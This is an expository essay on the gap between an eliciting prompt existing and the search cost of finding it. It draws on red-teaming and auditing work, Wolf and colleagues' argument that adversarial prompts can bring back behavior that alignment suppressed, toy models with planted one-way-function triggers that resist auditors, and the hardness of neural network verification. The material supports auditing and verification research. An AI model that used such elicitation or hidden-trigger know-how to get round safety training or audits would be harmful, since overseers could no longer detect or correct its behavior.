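# Whether a prompt that elicits a behavior exists, and what it costs to find it

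## What is the difference between a prompt existing and a prompt being findable?

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it. People who use, test or attack language models often want a prompt that brings out a particular kind of output, called an eliciting prompt. It is easy to confuse the question of whether an eliciting prompt exists with the question of how much computation it takes to find one, which is called the search cost. The answers can be unrelated. A mathematician can prove that an eliciting prompt exists without knowing what it looks like, and a search program can find one in minutes without using any theory.

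The difference matters for auditing. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) treats auditing as a search, before a model's release, for prompts that set off unexpected behavior. An auditor who has only an existence proof knows that the model can misbehave, but not whether any user will ever come across the prompt. If a search finds no such prompt, one may still exist.

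### How a prompt becomes an output

Language models work on tokens, units of text that are often a word or a piece of a word. A model's vocabulary is the finite list of tokens it can process. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, assign each token a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and do all further computation on those vectors. From the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule picks one, and the model runs again with that token added to the text.

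A claim that a prompt "produces" an output is incomplete unless it names the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt always leads to the same output. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many outputs, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Jones and colleagues note that if a whole output has a probability above one half, greedy decoding is sure to produce it, because each token's probability must then be above one half too. But greedy decoding can also produce outputs that sampling rarely would. If it produces 20 tokens that each had probability 0.6, sampling would give that same output only about once in 27,000 tries.

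How easily a prompt can be found also depends on the searcher's access to the model. White-box access includes the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its gradients (which show how a small change in the embeddings would change the output probabilities). Black-box access allows the searcher only to send prompts and read the outputs. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed the search method in *RLPROMPT* for black-box access, on the grounds that gradients take a lot of computation and that outsiders can only query some models.

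### What counts as success

We can't say whether a prompt exists or can be found until we specify what it should achieve. A target behavior is a test that can be run on an output. Jones and colleagues write it as a score for each pair of prompt and output. The score might be 1 if the output is exactly a certain name and 0 otherwise, or it might be high when the prompt is in French and the output is in English. The details of the test can determine whether the problem is interesting. For example, when Jones and colleagues looked for prompts that lead to a given output, they required the prompt and output to share no tokens, because otherwise a prompt could succeed by getting the model to copy text from it.

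Under sampling, the test also needs a threshold. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies prompts made of tokens from the vocabulary, sets the threshold on the loss. For a single question and answer, the loss is minus the logarithm of the answer's probability. A prompt counts if it brings the loss down to some level α, which means giving the answer a probability of at least $e^{-\alpha}$, or roughly one half when α is 0.7. Lowering α can rule out a prompt that counted before, so whether a prompt exists depends on the threshold as well as the model.

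### Four tasks

With a target behavior in hand, there are four different things one might want to do.

Checking a given prompt takes little compute, because you only have to run the model and apply the test to the output. If the model samples its outputs and the target is a broad property, such as "the output is in English", rather than one exact string, checking can take repeated runs, but nobody regards this as the hard part.

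Whether an eliciting prompt exists within some length limit is a yes-or-no question. Finding one means producing its tokens, which also proves that one exists. But someone can show that a prompt exists without finding one, for instance through a counting argument or knowledge of how the model was built.

Someone who claims that a prompt elicits a behavior can show the prompt, and a skeptic can check it in seconds. There is no obvious equivalent for proving that no such prompt exists. The direct method is to test every prompt and see that each one fails. Anything shorter requires an argument about the model's internals that covers all prompts at once.

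An oracle that could answer whether any eliciting prompt begins with a given sequence of tokens could also be used to find such a prompt. One would ask about each possible first token until the answer is yes, keep that token, and move on to the next position. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 500,000 questions. An existence proof provides much less, because it gives the answer to only one of these questions, whether there is any eliciting prompt when no tokens have been fixed.

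### The size of the haystack

A vocabulary of 50,000 is a realistic round figure. Prompts of exactly ten tokens then number

$$50{,}000^{10} \approx 9.8 \times 10^{46},$$

or about $10^{47}$. Deng and colleagues give the general form: brute-force search over prompts of length T costs on the order of the vocabulary size raised to the power T. A machine that checked a billion prompts a second would need around $3 \times 10^{30}$ years for the ten-token case, and ten tokens is a short sentence.

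If solutions are common, a searcher doesn't need to try every prompt. The number of tries needed depends on the solution density p, the probability that a prompt drawn from a stated distribution elicits the behavior. If the draws are independent, the chance that N of them all fail is $(1-p)^N$, and the average number of draws up to and including the first success is $1/p$. For small p, $1/p$ draws give about a 63% chance of at least one success, and $3/p$ draws give about 95%. At a density of one in a thousand, a few thousand random draws will very likely include a success.

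Prompts that elicit a behavior can be very numerous and still be hard to find. Suppose that $10^{30}$ different ten-token prompts all work. Their density among all ten-token prompts is only about $10^{-17}$, so blind sampling needs around $10^{17}$ tries, which would take three years at a billion tries a second.

The words "from a stated distribution" matter too, because the distribution determines how common successful prompts are. Prompts that make a model output a sentence in French may be rare among strings of random tokens, but they are probably the majority among polite English requests that mention French. Restricting the search to natural text can also make effective prompts harder to find. For tasks such as sorting reviews by sentiment, Deng and colleagues' method found prompts that worked well and were often ungrammatical gibberish. A search confined to fluent English would hardly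 ever have proposed such gibberish.

### Two toy models

The $1/p$ rule describes blind search, but most searches are not blind. Two hypothetical models show how much this difference matters. Each takes a prompt of exactly ten tokens and answers "yes" or "no", and the target behavior is "yes".

Model A outputs "yes" whenever the prompt's first token is in a certain half of the vocabulary. The density of such prompts under uniform sampling is one half, so someone who knows nothing about the model needs two guesses on average to find one. The chance of 20 failures in a row is below one in a million.

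Model B contains a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Its builder drew ten tokens at random as a secret prompt, applied the function to them, and stored the result in the model. The model applies the same function to any prompt it receives and outputs "yes" only if the result equals the stored value. The builder knows that an eliciting prompt exists because they started from one. If the function's values are long enough, say 256 bits, the secret is almost surely the only solution, and the density is about $10^{-47}$.

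White-box access does not help the stranger find the prompt. Even after reading every weight of model B, recognizing the function, and copying out the stored value, the stranger must still find an input that the function maps to that value, and a one-way function makes this infeasible. An input condition that someone has deliberately built into a model this way is called a planted trigger.

Density alone does not explain the difference between A and B. Suppose a version of model B compares the prompt with the secret token by token and raises the probability of "yes" slightly with each match, although "no" stays more probable until all ten tokens are right. The density is still $10^{-47}$, but a stranger who can see the probabilities can try all 50,000 tokens in the first position, keep the one that raises the probability, and go on to the second. This finds the whole secret in at most 500,000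 queries. A stranger who sees only the greedy answer gains nothing from these increases, which is one reason the type of access matters so much. The original model B resists this search because a wrong guess carries no information about how wrong it was. Practical search methods rely on partial signals like those in the modified version, and how strong these signals are in trained models is an empirical question.

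### Hardness in the worst case

Computer scientists describe a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the problem's size. The class P holds the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The class NP holds the yes-or-no problems where every yes has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku as an example, since filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a full grid takes seconds. Deciding whether an eliciting prompt exists is in NP if the prompt's length is limited and the test for the behavior runs quickly, because the prompt serves as the proof.

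When Basu and Sabin wrote at the end of November 2026, it was still publicly unknown whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ.

Much of what theorists can establish without settling that question comes from reductions. A reduction is a fast translation that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same yes-or-no answer. If problem X reduces to problem Y, a fast algorithm for Y would give a fast one for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition has three options, each stating that a particular variable is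 true or that it is false, and is met if at least one option holds. Yu and colleagues proved, by a reduction from 3-SAT, that deciding whether a suitable hard prompt exists is NP-complete.

The definition of "NP-complete" never implied "takes exponential time", and since October 2026 it has been wrong to read it that way. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the widely used assumption that 3-SAT on n variables needs a number of steps exponential in n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and a proof formalized in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Such an algorithm can still be far from polynomial, so this does not settle P versus NP. It may also be useless on real inputs. OpenAI announced its own subexponential algorithm at about the same time, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation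 of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer.

Any NP-completeness result about prompts has two further limits. First, it describes how difficulty grows across a family of ever larger models or tasks. For one fixed model and ten-token prompts, the search space is a constant, $10^{47}$, so the theory in its strict form does not apply. Second, it describes the worst case. If P and NP differ, every fast algorithm fails on some instances, but other instances may be trivial. Model A is an instance of the problem that Yu and colleagues proved NP-complete, and it can be solved in two guesses.

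### Hardness on average

The builder of model B draws a secret at random and needs the problem to be hard for that particular draw, so worst-case hardness is not enough. The builder needs average-case hardness, which means that randomly drawn instances are hard for every efficient algorithm. One-way functions have this property by definition. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute the function. But given the function's value at a random input, any polynomial-time algorithm, including a randomized one, finds an input with that value only with a probability that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. The input it finds need not be the original one.

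How hard a function is to invert depends on how its inputs are chosen. Multiplication is a leading candidate for a one-way function when the inputs are two large random primes, because nobody has published a fast way to factor the product on an ordinary computer. It stops being a candidate when the inputs are two random whole numbers, because the product is even three times out of four, and 2 and half the product are then a valid answer.

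Nobody has publicly proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would imply that P and NP differ, but the reverse implication is unknown, so model B rests on a stronger assumption than the hardness of NP-complete problems. In practice, people trust a particular function because experts have failed to invert it, and that trust can erode. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on December 2, 2026, US security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use but do not pose an immediate and widespread threat to them.

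If one-way functions exist, it can also be infeasible to tell whether an eliciting prompt exists at all. Cryptographers can turn any one-way function into a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random input into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. Suppose the builder of model B uses such a generator, then makes a twin whose stored value is a random string. Almost certainly no prompt leads to that value, so the twin never says "yes". A stranger with full access to both sets of weights has no feasible way to tell which model has an eliciting prompt.

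## How is it proved that an eliciting prompt exists?

Theorists usually prove that an eliciting prompt exists either by making assumptions about a model's probabilities or by designing a transformer by hand. Some of these proofs are constructive, meaning that they include a method for producing the prompt. Even then, the prompt can be hard to find, because the method may require something that nobody has.

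### Guessing the author

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) introduce a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds and use it to argue that if training makes a behavior rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back. They score every sentence between −1 and +1 for a behavior such as agreeableness. A model's expected score is the average over the sentences it might produce next, and a prompt elicits the target behavior if it brings that score below a given negative number.

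The central assumption is that the model's probabilities are a mixture of two components:

$$P(s) = w\,P_-(s) + (1-w)\,P_+(s)$$

Here s is a whole text, $P_-$ is an ill-behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and w is the share of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. It is as if a biased coin chose one of two authors to write the entire text. After a few sentences, a reader can start to guess which author was chosen. A prompt acts as those first sentences, and the continuation depends on which author probably wrote them.

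The argument needs w to be above zero. It also needs the ill-behaved component to have an expected score of at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. Finally, the two components must be distinguishable. To test this, draw any number of sentences from $P_-$ and then one more. The new sentence must on average be more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, by a margin that never falls below a fixed β:

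$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P_-(s_{n+1}\mid s_1\ldots s_n)}{P_+(s_{n+1}\mid s_1\ldots s_n)}\right] > \beta > 0$$

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Now draw a prompt of n sentences from $P_-$. The logarithms add up, so the average of $\log (P_-(s)/P_+(s))$ over such prompts is above nβ. At least one prompt must reach the average, so some prompt is more than $e^{n\beta}$ times as probable under the ill-behaved component as under the well-behaved one. Bayes' rule gives the share of the ill-behaved component after that prompt:

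$$w(s)=\frac{w\,P_-(s)}{w\,P_-(s)+(1-w)\,P_+(s)}$$

Suppose w is one in a million, β is 3, and each sentence carries exactly β of evidence. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by $e^3$, or about 20.

| Sentences in the prompt | Share of the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 6 | 98.5% |

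For the first three sentences an observer would notice almost nothing, and three sentences later the model is nearly all ill-behaved component. Wolf and colleagues show that the model's expected score then differs from that of the ill-behaved component by at most $2\frac{1-w}{w}\cdot\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}$. It follows that some prompt of

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{w}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

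sentences brings the expected score below γ + ε. With the numbers above and ε = 0.1, this comes to 5.8, so six sentences are enough. If training made the behavior another million times rarer, eleven would be enough. A filter that generates 100 responses and keeps the best-behaved one adds (log 100)/β, or about one and a half sentences. A fixed instruction that the developer puts before the user's text helps more, because under some further assumptions the length in the guarantee grows in proportion to the length of the instruction.

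### Who can sample the bad component?

So far this proves only that one suitable prompt exists. Wolf and colleagues also prove that most sufficiently long samples from $P_-$ work if the evidence per sentence doesn't vary too much. For agreeableness, they estimated β at 20 and the variance of the evidence at 50 per sentence. If log(1/w) is 30, the top of their estimated range, slightly more than five sentences are enough for nine samples in ten to succeed. The solution density is then at least 90% with $P_-$ as the stated distribution.

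Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the ill-behaved component $P_-$ cannot be sampled in real applications. Their proof shows how to construct the prompt from samples of $P_-$, but it does not bound how much searching is needed to find the prompt without them.

Model B, the toy model that outputs "yes" only when given a hidden ten-token secret, shows how large the gap can be. If the model generates its own prompts by drawing ten random tokens, the ill-behaved component is, loosely speaking, the text that starts with the secret and continues with "yes". This component makes up about $10^{-47}$ of the model's distribution. A single sample from it would reveal the secret, but someone who has all the weights and doesn't know the secret has no feasible way to draw that sample.

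For ordinary behaviors, a substitute may be good enough. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from Meta, on disagreeable statements. They then prompted the original model with text sampled from the copy. The original's behavior deteriorated after about three sentences, close to the length they had calculated from the fitted values of w and β. A default aligning instruction delayed this by about one sentence.

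This is decent evidence that such prompts can be found with little effort, since the search took one fine-tuning run and a few sampled sentences. But the experimenters needed a model they could fine-tune and examples of the behavior. An auditor looking for a behavior that nobody has seen has no such examples.

In the same experiments, the estimated β was about five times smaller for the model without reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on human ratings that makes chat models better behaved. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that this training may make bad behavior rarer, which lowers w and lengthens the required prompt, but also easier to distinguish, which raises β and shortens the prompt.

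### Is a language model really a mixture?

Wolf and colleagues use the mixture only as a way to write down the model's probabilities. The model can still be a single network, without two separate parts or a random choice between them. Because training text comes from many sources, one can treat the source as a hidden variable and sort the sources into a worse-behaved and a better-behaved group.

I would grant the reply, except that it covers only the easy part of the assumption.

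Any distribution can be split in two, but that doesn't guarantee an ill-behaved part that stays ill-behaved after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the rest.

A hypothetical model shows the difference. It writes each sentence as "yes" with probability 0.001 and "no" otherwise, regardless of what came before. "Yes" always has a nonzero probability, but no prompt makes it more likely. Suppose this model had a component that gave "yes" a probability above 1/2 after every prompt. That component would write ten in a row with a probability above 1/1,024, while the whole model does so with probability $10^{-30}$. The component's share of the model could then be at most about $10^{-27}$, and longer runs push that limit down to zero. So the mixture that the theorem needs does not exist for this model, even though the model can write "yes".

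Unlike this model, real language models respond to context. Whether they respond in the required way for a particular behavior is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues offer some evidence that they do, since their well-behaved and ill-behaved models remained distinguishable as the sampled prompts grew longer. They also show that a modified form of the argument holds if β shrinks slowly with the length of the prompt. They leave a fuller study of whether real models decompose this way to future work.

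Another limitation is that the score covers only the next sentence, so a model that writes one bad sentence and then apologizes would still meet the theorem's definition of misbehavior. Wolf and colleagues answer that one could score paragraphs instead, with different values of w and β. Long outputs require caution, though, because Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed transformer, a prompt much shorter than the answer has a vanishing effect on the answer's average loss per token.

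### Transformers built to be programmed

Instead of making assumptions about an existing model, one can design a model for which the desired prompts exist. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, built a single transformer that a prompt can turn into any computer program. The order of the claims matters:

*There is a transformer such that, for every computable function, there is a prompt that makes the transformer compute that function on every input.*

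The proof starts with a transformer chosen to have a prompt for every function, so it does not establish that a particular trained model has one. For example, if a transformer's weights make it answer "no" to everything, no prompt can elicit a different answer.

Qiu and colleagues' prompt is a program in a simple language. Its instructions move along two tapes of zeros and ones, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on whether the current digit is 0 or 1, or halt. The vocabulary has 23 tokens. The transformer executes the program by writing out a record of each step, from which it can reconstruct the state of the tapes. A prompt of three tokens computes the function that returns its input unchanged: an opening marker, the halt instruction and a closing marker.

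This proof is constructive, so anyone who has a program for the function can translate it mechanically into a prompt, without any search. If any part is hard, it is writing the program. The design depends on some idealizations. Qiu and colleagues assume exact arithmetic, although they show that the number of bits required grows only with the logarithm of the input length plus the running time. They also replace softmax attention, which spreads some weight over every earlier position in the text, with hardmax attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions.

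Much of the other work on universality concerns soft prompts, which are sequences of freely chosen vectors fed to the model in place of token embeddings. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) likewise starts from a class of functions and a permitted error, then constructs a transformer that soft prompts can steer to approximate any function in the class within that error. It also identifies failures of weaker transformers. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, point out that such results rely on particular weights, which training may never find or even approximate.

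Hsu and Lai's own theorem covers almost every one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights. They start from a classical method that estimates a function at a new point by averaging its known values, giving nearby points more weight. Attention also computes a weighted average, so for each known point they solve a system of linear equations to get a vector that makes the attention weights match the classical method's. These vectors, one per known point, form the soft prompt.

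Building this prompt requires the model's weights and samples of the target function, but the computation is ordinary linear algebra. The prompt's length can be a problem. For functions with a bounded slope on a d-dimensional domain, the error bound with n vectors shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. Halving the bound takes about three times as many vectors when $d = 1$ and 64 times as many when $d = 10$.

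Hsu and Lai come much closer to a claim about "this model", because their result holds for nearly any random weights. But their network outputs a number rather than text, and the vectors in their construction need not be the embeddings of actual tokens.

The universality proofs for trained language models are demonstrations. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) presents one prompt that makes Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a string-rewriting system under greedy decoding. That system can simulate any computer program. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) reports a similar prompt for Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, with 1,857 rules. An automated trial-and-error search found that prompt, using feedback about which rules the model still got wrong. Model B does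 not provide this kind of partial signal.

Here the prompt exists for a specific trained model, and a skeptic can check it rule by rule. But "universal" describes what the model can compute, which doesn't guarantee that it can be prompted to show a given behavior. The simulation works in a code, where certain strings of tokens stand for the symbols of the rewriting system. If a simulated program composed a polite letter in French, the letter would appear only in this code, and a test for French in the model's output would miss it.

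### More answers than prompts

There are also proofs that some eliciting prompts don't exist, the simplest of which is by counting. Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to exactly one output. With a vocabulary of four tokens and prompts of at most two tokens, there are 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 prompts, including the empty one, but $4^3 = 64$ possible three-token answers. At least 43 answers therefore have no eliciting prompt, whatever the model. Under sampling, if a prompt elicits an answer when it gives that answer a probability of at least one half, each prompt can elicit at most two answers, so at least 22 answers have no eliciting prompt.

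Yu and colleagues use this argument to show that, for every transformer, there are long answers that no prompt can produce if prompts must be shorter than the answer by some fixed proportion. With a vocabulary of 50,000, prompts of ten tokens can reach at most about one in 50,000 of the possible eleven-token answers. This limits the size of the reachable set, the set of all outputs that some prompt within the length limit can produce. Experiments are needed to measure how close trained models come to this limit.

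The number of possible prompts also limits how many answers one prompt can control at once. There are about 2^156 ten-token prompts, and 157 yes-or-no questions have 2^157 possible patterns of answers. Each prompt produces only one pattern under greedy decoding, so for any model and any list of 157 such questions, at least one pattern has no ten-token prompt that produces it.

Counting proves that some answers are unreachable without identifying any of them, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether a specific output is reachable. Nearly all eleven-token strings are gibberish, so every answer that anyone would care about may still fit under the ceiling.

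The counting argument does not apply to longer prompts. A model that copies text from its prompt can produce any answer if the prompt is long enough to contain it. Yu and colleagues' incompleteness theorem covers the case where the same prompt has to work for several queries. It shows that for some sets of queries, no transformer with fixed weights has a suitable hard prompt for every possible set of answers, even if the permitted prompt length grows as a fixed power of the answer length.

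The proof uses two queries of equal length whose required answers share a long opening and differ only in the last token. There are only finitely many short prompts, so the opening can be chosen so that none of them produces it, and any prompt that works must be long. But in a very long text, softmax attention spreads its weight over so many positions that the few tokens where the queries differ hardly affect the output. At the last token of the answer, the model's probabilities are therefore almost the same for both queries. The probabilities of the two correct last tokens add up to at most 1.1, so the average loss is at least −ln 0.55, or about 0.6, and no prompt can meet a stricter threshold.

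Yu and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict Qiu and colleagues' theorem, because the settings are different. One relevant difference is that hardmax attention can put all its weight on a single position however long the text is, so a long prompt doesn't necessarily take attention away from the query.

The outcome also changes if the designer knows the queries in advance and limits the length of the answers. Yu and colleagues prove that some transformer then has a working prompt for every set of answers, provided that no query is the beginning of another. They assign each set of answers its own prompt and use a transformer that stores the whole table. For two queries with two-token answers and a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has about $6 \times 10^{18}$ entries. Someone who has the table can look up the right prompt immediately, but the proof doesn't give anyone else a quick way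 to find it.

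## How hard is it to prove that no eliciting input exists?

To rule out a particular bad output, an auditor needs a proof about that output and that model. This is a case of neural network verification, the task of deciding whether any input in an allowed set leads a given network to a bad output. For a language model, the allowed inputs could be all prompts of up to ten tokens, and the bad outputs could be those that show the target behavior.

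Most work on verification concerns much smaller networks that take numbers rather than text. In one standard test problem, networks with 300 neurons take five numbers about the state of nearby aircraft and recommend a turn to avoid a collision. A program called a verifier must either prove that no state in a given range leads to certain wrong recommendations or find a state that does.

A bad input, also called a counterexample, is enough to prove that one exists, just as an eliciting prompt is, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove absence in general. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the annual competition for verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A verifier that reports a counterexample has to supply it, and the organizers run the network on it, but a verifier that reports that none exists supplies no evidence.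 In 2026, eight of the 13 verifiers returned at least one result that the organizers counted as incorrect, a category that includes missing counterexamples. Requiring checkable proofs of absence is a longer-term goal.

Even a model's builder sometimes lacks proof that no eliciting prompt exists. For example, the builder of model B's twin, which stores a random string, knows that a matching prompt is extremely unlikely to exist but has no feasible way to confirm that none does.

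### Turning a logical formula into a network

The standard hardness proof concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), where ReLU(x) is the larger of x and 0. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows how to translate any 3-SAT formula into such a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of conditions, called clauses, that each contain three options, called literals.

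Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A clause with literals a, b and c becomes

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-(a+b+c))$$

The literal "not p" becomes 1 − p. If at least one literal is 1, the ReLU gives 0 and the clause has the value 1. If all three are 0, the ReLU gives 1 and the clause has the value 0.

Take the formula with the two clauses "p or q or r" and "not p or not q or r". The network adds the values of the clauses:

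$$y=\big[1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-(p+q+r))\big]+\big[1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-((1-p)+(1-q)+r))\big]$$

| p | q | r | First clause | Second clause | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the "bad" output is y = 2, then a bad input is a solution to the formula.

This works only if every input is 0 or 1, but a network accepts any number. For example, no truth value of p satisfies both clauses of the formula "(p or p or p) and (not p or not p or not p)". But if p is 1/2, the literals in each clause add up to 1.5, so both clauses have the value 1 and y is 2, which is the bad output.

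To exclude such inputs, Sälzer and Lange give the network an extra output for each variable:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tfrac12-p\right)+\mathrm{ReLU}\left(p-\tfrac12\right)-\tfrac12$$

This is 0 only when p is 0 or 1, and it is −1/2 at p = 1/2. An output now counts as bad only if y equals the number of clauses and all the extra outputs are 0, so a bad input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Since the network needs only a few neurons per clause and variable, the translation is a reduction from 3-SAT, and verification is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The competition's organizers use the same idea to catch faulty verifiers, with a benchmark of networks made from 100 random formulas whose answers they know in advance.

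NP-completeness also requires verification to be in NP, so a yes answer needs a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. The bad input may not be a usable proof because it consists of real numbers, which might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on, passing their input through, and which are off. With these states fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming can find a suitable input in polynomial time if one exists.

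By the same argument, ruling out every possible list proves that no eliciting input exists. This is easy for a network with five ReLUs, which has 32 lists, but a network with 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$.

### Smaller networks are no escape

Guy Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed with the claim but found a flaw in each half of its proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had proposed the bad input as the proof to check, without limiting its number of digits. In the other half, they tried to force each input close to 0 or 1 by requiring that

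$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon-p)+\mathrm{ReLU}(p+\varepsilon-1)$$

lie between 0 and a small number ε. At p = 1/2 both terms are 0, so the device lets 1/2 through. In fact it lets through every number from 0 to 1. Katz and colleagues fixed this device in a later version of their paper, and Sälzer and Lange repaired both halves.

Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem remains NP-complete even for networks with a single output and one hidden layer (a layer of neurons between input and output). In their proof, each variable p, which must lie between 0 and 1, adds its distance from 1/2 to the output, and each clause subtracts ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)). With n variables, the output reaches n/2 only if every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. For the contradictory formula about p, the highest possible output is 1/6, short of the required 1/2.

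Restricting the number of neurons per layer doesn't help either, if the network can have many layers. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, November 2026) proved that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks of width 4, which have at most four neurons in any hidden layer. Such a network can take just four numbers as input, but a single number can hold a long string of zeros and ones in its digits. The proof encodes the string in base 4, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The gap between the two digits lets a ReLU network extract them one at a time.

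In practical verification, the allowed inputs form a convex set, which contains every point between any two of its members. This creates a difficulty because the set then includes numbers with invalid digits. The new construction uses the fourth coordinate to flag any input in which the network reads an invalid digit. A companion paper from 2026 had already proved NP-completeness at widths 3 and 4 by a different method.

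Worst-case results like these are weak evidence about how hard typical networks are to verify. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers solved all 186 aircraft problems, proving that no counterexample exists in 139 and finding one in 47, with a time limit of about two minutes per problem. Some of these problems had originally taken days. But Ladner and colleagues also report that, on six image classifiers trained to be robust, the winning verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. The unanswered share ranged from about 1% to 14% across the networks.

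Many networks use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, which may make the exact problem harder. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that an algorithm can exactly verify all networks with common smooth functions, such as the sigmoid, if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. The logician Alfred Tarski had asked whether such a decision algorithm exists, and the question was still open when they wrote. If a small error in the output is allowed, the problem is NP-complete again. Bournez and colleagues show that width 6 is then enough to make the problem hard for most common smooth functions, including GELU, which GPT-2 uses.

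### Transformers and texts of any length

A transformer can in principle read texts of any length, so there may be no algorithm that can always decide whether an eliciting input exists. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the problem of deciding whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. An encoder here is a transformer that reads a whole text and accepts or rejects it rather than continuing it. If accepting a text counts as the target behavior, this problem is the same as deciding whether an eliciting input exists.

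The problem is undecidable for one idealized class of encoders, meaning no algorithm always answers it correctly. These encoders calculate with unlimited precision, mark each position in the text with exact numbers that keep growing, and use hardmax attention.

The proof starts from a tiling puzzle with a finite set of tiles, rules about which tiles can be neighbors, and a required first and last tile. The task is to fill a triangle, whose size the solver can choose. No algorithm can determine for every such puzzle whether a solution exists, because the rows of a tiling can record the successive steps of a computer program. Sälzer and colleagues construct an encoder that takes a tiling as text, with the tiles listed row by row. The encoder computes each tile's row and column from its position in the text, then uses attention to retrieve the next tile in the same row and the tile in the same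 column of the next row. It accepts the text if all the rules hold, so it accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

This is the most extreme case of absence being harder to prove than existence. If the encoder accepts some text, trying all texts in order of length will eventually find one. If it accepts none, there may be no proof of that. If a proof always existed, an algorithm could alternate between trying texts and trying proofs until it reached an answer, but no algorithm can do this for every encoder.

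A limit on the length of the text makes the problem decidable, because an algorithm can try every text up to the limit. The problem's difficulty then depends on the notation for the limit, because complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the problem's description. In unary notation, a limit of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 marks to write. An eliciting text within the limit is then no longer than the description, so it can serve as a proof that is quick to check, and the problem is NP-complete.

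In binary notation, the same limit takes ten digits, and a limit of a billion takes only 30. An accepted text can then be exponentially longer than the description, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is the counterpart of NP in which checking a proof can take exponential time, and its complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The two versions have the same encoder and texts and differ only in how the limit is written. The unary version is the more natural description for an auditor who can run the model on a prompt of the maximum length.

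Real computers also store each number in a fixed number of bits, which makes the problem decidable even without a length limit. The encoder can then distinguish only a limited number of situations, so one can cut stretches from a very long accepted text and the encoder will still accept it. If the position markings repeat at regular intervals, the shortest accepted text, if any exists, is at most exponentially long in the size of the encoder, and the problem is in NEXPTIME. For arbitrary markings, Sälzer and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME. The search is finite but may take far too long for any computer to finish.

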